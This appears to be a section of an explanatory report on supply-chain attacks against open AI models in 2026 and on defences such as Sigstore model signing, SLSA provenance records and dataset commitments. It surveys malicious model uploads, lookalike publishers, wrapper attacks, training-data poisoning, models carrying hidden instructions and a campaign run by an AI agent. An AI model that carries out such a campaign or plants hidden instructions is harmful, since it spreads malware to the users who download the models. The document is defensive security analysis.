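In all five of the 2026 campaigns that used models as bait, the attackers published the models themselves. A new account and an attractive name were enough, so they didn't have to break into an honest developer's account.

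In July 2026, an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. In its *Security incident disclosure*, Hugging Face (2026) reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that it hosts). It also checked the software packages it publishes and found them clean. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove that the intruder lacked the access to release one. The incident shows that an intruder can get inside a hub, but it is not a confirmed case of tampering.

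The nearest confirmed cases involve software or training. Besides the PyTorch dependency, attackers compromised the Ultralytics package, which developers use to run the YOLO image models. According to Nguyen and colleagues, they changed the code that downloads and loads models so that it ran a cryptominer first. The attack did not target the models. The ByteDance intern did interfere with a model, but during training and from inside the company.

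This record therefore contains no confirmed case of someone altering an honest publisher's finished model on a hub. Some cases may have gone undetected. Few publishers sign their models, so users have little chance of noticing a swapped file, and a small change to the weights may produce no visible symptom. But the true number could also be zero or close to it, because an attacker who can collect thousands of downloads with a new account has little reason to do the harder work of breaking into someone else's.

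### Are these the most urgent problems?

Against the objection that open models have more urgent problems, Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that "these risks are already being exploited".

The events of 2026 support them for malicious uploads. The attackers returned after Hugging Face removed their accounts, and one of them had an AI agent do the work. Automated checks missed the most popular fake Qwen2 model and the agent's second upload. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the Mir2k files either. Since an agent can now build and publish a malicious model within a day, the small number of campaigns so far is a poor guide to how many there will be.

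The known damage is still modest. Attackers made about $5,000 from the fake Qwen2 models, the AI-run campaign had no known victim, and nobody has published a count of infected computers for the other three. No known incident on a model hub has come close to the SolarWinds attack, which opened a way into thousands of companies.

Judging urgency also requires comparison, and Meiklejohn and colleagues do not compare supply-chain attacks with any other problem of open models. A fair ranking would need figures for the harm each problem causes, but for supply-chain attacks there are mostly download counts. Critics can therefore still object that other problems deserve priority, but no longer on the grounds that the attacks are hypothetical.

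This objection is strongest against the demand for protection from tampering, because nobody has yet confirmed an attack in which someone altered an honest publisher's model. A hub that wants to stop the attacks people have actually suffered should first screen new accounts and the code that comes with models, and library developers should make the safe settings the default. Protection from tampering may still be worth having if it takes little effort, but the case for it then depends on how little effort it takes and how much damage a single successful attack could do.

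## What signing and provenance records can and cannot do

Signing a model takes its publisher one login and, for most models, a few seconds or minutes of computer time. Anyone who downloads the model can then check who signed it and whether its files have changed since. The signature doesn't show that the signer is honest or that the model is safe.

### One signature, step by step

Older signing systems require a developer to guard a secret key for years, and anyone who steals the key can sign in the developer's name. Maruseac and his co-authors recommend Sigstore, a free service that lets people sign with a login they already have and a key they use only once. As Meiklejohn and colleagues describe it, signing and checking a model goes like this:

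1. The publisher logs in to an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a token, which proves control of the account.
2. The publisher's computer creates a pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking signatures.
3. The computer sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, which returns a certificate linking the key to the account. The certificate may expire after only ten minutes.
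4. The signing tool hashes the model's files and lists the hashes in a manifest.
5. The tool signs the manifest with the private key, which nobody needs again.
6. The tool enters the signature and certificate in Sigstore's transparency log, a public record that people can add to but not alter. It gets back a proof that the log contains the entry.
7. The publisher uploads the model together with a small file that holds the manifest, signature, certificate and proof.
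8. A user downloads everything, tells the tool whose signature to expect, and runs the check. The tool verifies the signature, certificate and proof, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

One manifest covers the whole model because separate signatures would let someone combine validly signed files from different versions. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out a common format for such manifests on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signing on a copy of IBM's Granite model. The signed copy passed verification at first, but failed after one configuration file was deleted.

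The log can help publishers detect signatures made without their permission. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who signs a new model in the company's name. The log can't prevent this, but the signature leaves a public entry that the company can find. Web browsers rely on a similar system, which engineers created after intruders broke into DigiNotar, an issuer of website certificates, in 2011. Such a log helps only if publishers watch it for entries they did not make.

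### Hashing a large file in pieces

Standard hash functions read a file from beginning to end, and each step depends on the one before, so a computer can't share the work on one file among several processors. The signing tool therefore divides a large file into chunks, one gigabyte each by default, hashes the chunks separately, and then hashes the list of results:

H(H(C1) || H(C2) || ... || H(Cn))

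Here H is the hash function, C1 to Cn are the chunks, and the two bars mean "joined end to end". A 3 GB file has three chunks, which three processors can hash at the same time. With SHA-256, each result is 32 bytes long. The tool joins the three results into 96 bytes and hashes those to get the final hash. If someone changes a single bit in the second chunk, H(C2) changes, and so does the final hash. The final hash differs from an ordinary hash of the whole file and depends on the chunk size, so the publisher and the user have to use the same chunk size.

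### Does signing cost too much?

Meiklejohn and colleagues timed their tool in 2025 on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory. These are four of the nine models they signed:

| Model | Size of all files | Hashing | Hashing and signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 GB | 0.88 s | 1.36 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 GB | 1.05 s | 1.48 s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 167 s | 168 s |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 1,941 s | 1,941 s |

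The steps other than hashing took about half a second for most models and less than a second for all of them. In a separate test, hashing a single 1 TB file took 800 seconds, which added 19% to the 4,151 seconds it had taken to save the file.

The time jumps between the second and third rows because the larger model did not fit in the server's memory, so the server had to read more of it from disk. The times for small models therefore make the process look fast, and someone with a slower disk or less memory will wait longer.

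These figures show that signing time is not a good reason for a publisher to leave a model unsigned. Half an hour is very little compared with the time needed to train a model with 405 billion parameters, and the publisher signs each version only once.

Users also have to hash a model's files to verify it, which is easy to overlook. The rest of verification takes only about six milliseconds. Maruseac's advice, in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), is to sign a model at training and "verify it every time you use it". For the largest Llama model, that would add half an hour to every start on a powerful server. The download would take much longer, about five hours at one gigabit per second, but a company that often restarts its servers would notice the delay. The manifest lets users reduce it by checking only the files they load.

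Signing during training is also less convenient because checkpoints can be huge. Chaudhuri and colleagues left checkpoint signing off by default in 2024 to avoid the delays, even though signatures would expose a corrupted checkpoint.

### Is it too early?

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that model hubs can start signing first, in reply to the objection that AI tools are still changing too fast. This is practical because the signature is in a separate file and the signing tool hashes the model's files without interpreting them, so a new model format doesn't need a new kind of signature.

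Signing a model only at the hub leaves it unprotected between training and upload. An insider could alter the model in the company's own storage, and the publisher would then sign the altered version. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore distinguish the person who trains a model from the person who publishes it, and prefer signing as early as possible.

The objection that it is too early applies more strongly to records of how a model was made. The training systems have to produce these records because a hub can't derive them from the finished files. In 2024 the white paper listed basic questions the industry had yet to settle, including what a record should contain and whether it should name a dataset or identify every example in it.

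### What a provenance record adds

A signature alone connects a set of files to an identity. A provenance record also lists what went into the model and the steps that produced it. A company that discovers a poisoned dataset can use these records to find the models it has to retrain.

Maruseac and his co-authors recommend a standard called SLSA, or Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Google published it in 2021, based on an internal system that stops any single employee from putting unapproved code into production. SLSA's Build track defines the levels for build processes. Level 0 has no requirements. Level 1 requires a record of how the software was built, which helps people find mistakes. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign the record, to protect against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a platform hardened against tampering during the build.

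The higher levels are hard to reach for models. They require the software that writes the record to run where the person who starts the job can't interfere with it. Ordinary software developers can use a shared build service for this. For training, Chaudhuri and colleagues explain, somebody would have to create reusable services that work with specialised chips and isolate long jobs that use enormous resources. Google was exploring a way around this by reconstructing a model's inputs from its storage logs. Such logs can record every file a job opened, but it is often difficult to tell which dataset or model a low-level entry refers to.

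Even a level 3 record would not reveal that a dataset is poisoned. It would list the dataset accurately, which would help once somebody discovered the poison by other means.

### Committing to the training data

A company may want to answer questions about its training data without publishing the data. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes the contents of a dataset without revealing them.

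The company uses a secret key to compute a random-looking position for each entry, where it stores a hash of the entry mixed with a random number. It combines these hashes in a tree, pair by pair, until a single hash remains, and publishes that one. If a photographer later asks whether a picture is in the dataset, the company computes the picture's position, proves that it did so correctly, and shows either that the picture is there or that the position is empty. The photographer learns nothing about the content of the other entries.

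Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and producing or checking a proof took tens of microseconds. The researchers could not test larger sets in memory, but they expect disk storage to allow billions of entries.

Because the method relies on hashes, it matches only exact copies. If the company had cropped the picture before training on it, the company could truthfully prove that the original was not in the training data.

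The researchers acknowledge a bigger gap, which is that nothing proves the company trained its model on the data it committed to. A dishonest company could leave the photographer's pictures out of the commitment and train on them anyway. A company could close the gap by showing the data and a transcript of the training to a trusted regulator, or by training on hardware that attests to what it processed. It could also publish a mathematical proof of the training that doesn't reveal the data, but such proofs were not yet practical for large models when the paper appeared. For now, a commitment mainly prevents a company from later changing its claim about which data it used.

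### Which attacks the remedies address

| Attack | Does checking the signature expose it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a model on the hub after signing | Yes | |
| Someone alters the wrapper or settings files | Only if the signature covers those files | Signing everything in the release |
| An attacker publishes under a lookalike name | Only if the user checks the signer's identity | Screening of new accounts |
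| A malicious publisher signs malware | No | Scans, safer formats, a sandbox |
| An attacker poisons the data or interferes with training | No | Provenance records, to find the affected models |

Maruseac and his co-authors designed the system for the case in the first row. Google says signing gives users a model they can trust, provided that the training infrastructure "is trustworthy and not compromised". If an intruder has corrupted the training, the company unknowingly signs a bad model, and the model passes every check.

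The second row matters because many publishers sign only part of what they release. Arif and colleagues, who hid their attack in a wrapper and metadata, concede that signing and verifying the complete release would have prevented it. They add that this is rare on open hubs because people treat templates and settings as files to edit freely.

A lookalike name can still fool users when models are signed, because anyone can get a valid signature for an account they control. The impostor behind a model like PoisonGPT could have signed it too. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper Maruseac helped edit for the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore tells users to decide whether they trust the signer before they check the signature. For its Granite models, IBM publishes the exact email address that users should enter in the verification command. The check doesn't protect a user who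 copies the address from an impostor's page.

It is less clear whether signing protects against stolen accounts. In a prototype that Google's team built with Kaggle, the hub automatically signed each model during upload, using the uploader's identity on the hub. This is convenient, but someone who stole the account could presumably get a valid signature the same way, and the owner would then have to notice the entry in the log. A publisher who signs with a separate company login is better protected, provided that users expect signatures from that login.

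The developer's signature also stops matching once a model is quantized, because quantizing rewrites the weights. The smaller version then needs a new signature from whoever made it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, a 2026 paper, takes its title from this difference between the signed model and the quantized one that people use.

Any account of how signing would have worked against the malicious models of 2026 is inference. Signing would probably have helped most with the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, but only if OpenAI had signed the original and users had insisted on that signature. The same reasoning applies to the fake Qwen2 and Llama models. Signing would probably have done little against the "uncensored" models with hidden instructions, because their users wanted a modified version and had no official signer to expect. The Mir2k account could also have signed both its harmless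 templates and the malicious ones that replaced them.

The July break-in at Hugging Face is a better argument for signatures. The company found no altered models, but users had to rely on its investigation. If publishers had signed their models beforehand, users could have checked for alterations themselves.

### Who signs and who checks

Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their changes with GPG, an older encryption program. The company's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that without a signature, anyone can label a change as someone else's work, such as Elon Musk's. To sign, a publisher has to create a key, upload the public half and configure the software that submits changes. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 that found fewer than 2% of models on the hub used this option. PyPI, the main library of Python packages, dropped a similar feature in 2023 after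 few people used it and many signatures proved impossible to verify.

The low uptake of GPG signing is the best evidence for the objection that signing is too burdensome, although the burden is on people's time rather than on computing resources. Chaudhuri and colleagues blame the work of managing keys, which Sigstore removes. Publishers still may not sign, since many may have skipped GPG because nobody asked them for a signature.

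Nvidia has been the clearest adopter since version 1.0 of the signing library came out in April 2025. According to CoSAI, Nvidia has used the OpenSSF format to sign every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It signs each version as a unit, including settings files. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. The Kaggle project was an experiment, so it does not show that Kaggle routinely signs models.

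Checking models has advanced less than signing them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto servers, reports that enforcement at download "remains manual". Red Hat sells a product that can refuse to start an application until the model's signature passes verification, but an administrator has to mark the applications it should cover. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code and found no checks of a model's hash or origin in the patterns they analysed.

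In *From Model to Trust*, a July 2025 talk at a scientific Python conference, Maruseac (2025) proposed extending signing well beyond the model file, with a single manifest for models, datasets and related files. Before using its models, a company could then check which of them were trained on a poisoned dataset. That September, CoSAI set out three stages for doing this. An organisation would first sign its models, then link each model's signature to those of the models it was built on, and finally attach records that software can check against the organisation's rules. Nvidia's catalogue is at the first stage.

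Most open models are on Hugging Face, whose official signing instructions still described GPG in September 2026 and did not mention Sigstore or the OpenSSF format. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the hub's content policy, which is separate from signing, bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but that Hugging Face enforces it unevenly. In October it removed a model advertised for offensive cyberattacks but left up similar ones, including others by the same creator.

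Nvidia may soon be able to change the Hugging Face hub's approach to signing. On 3 September it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *Nvidia kauft Hugging Face, jetzt unterschrieben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if competition authorities approve. In the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised to keep the hub open to every model builder and mentioned safety improvements, but made no commitment to signing.
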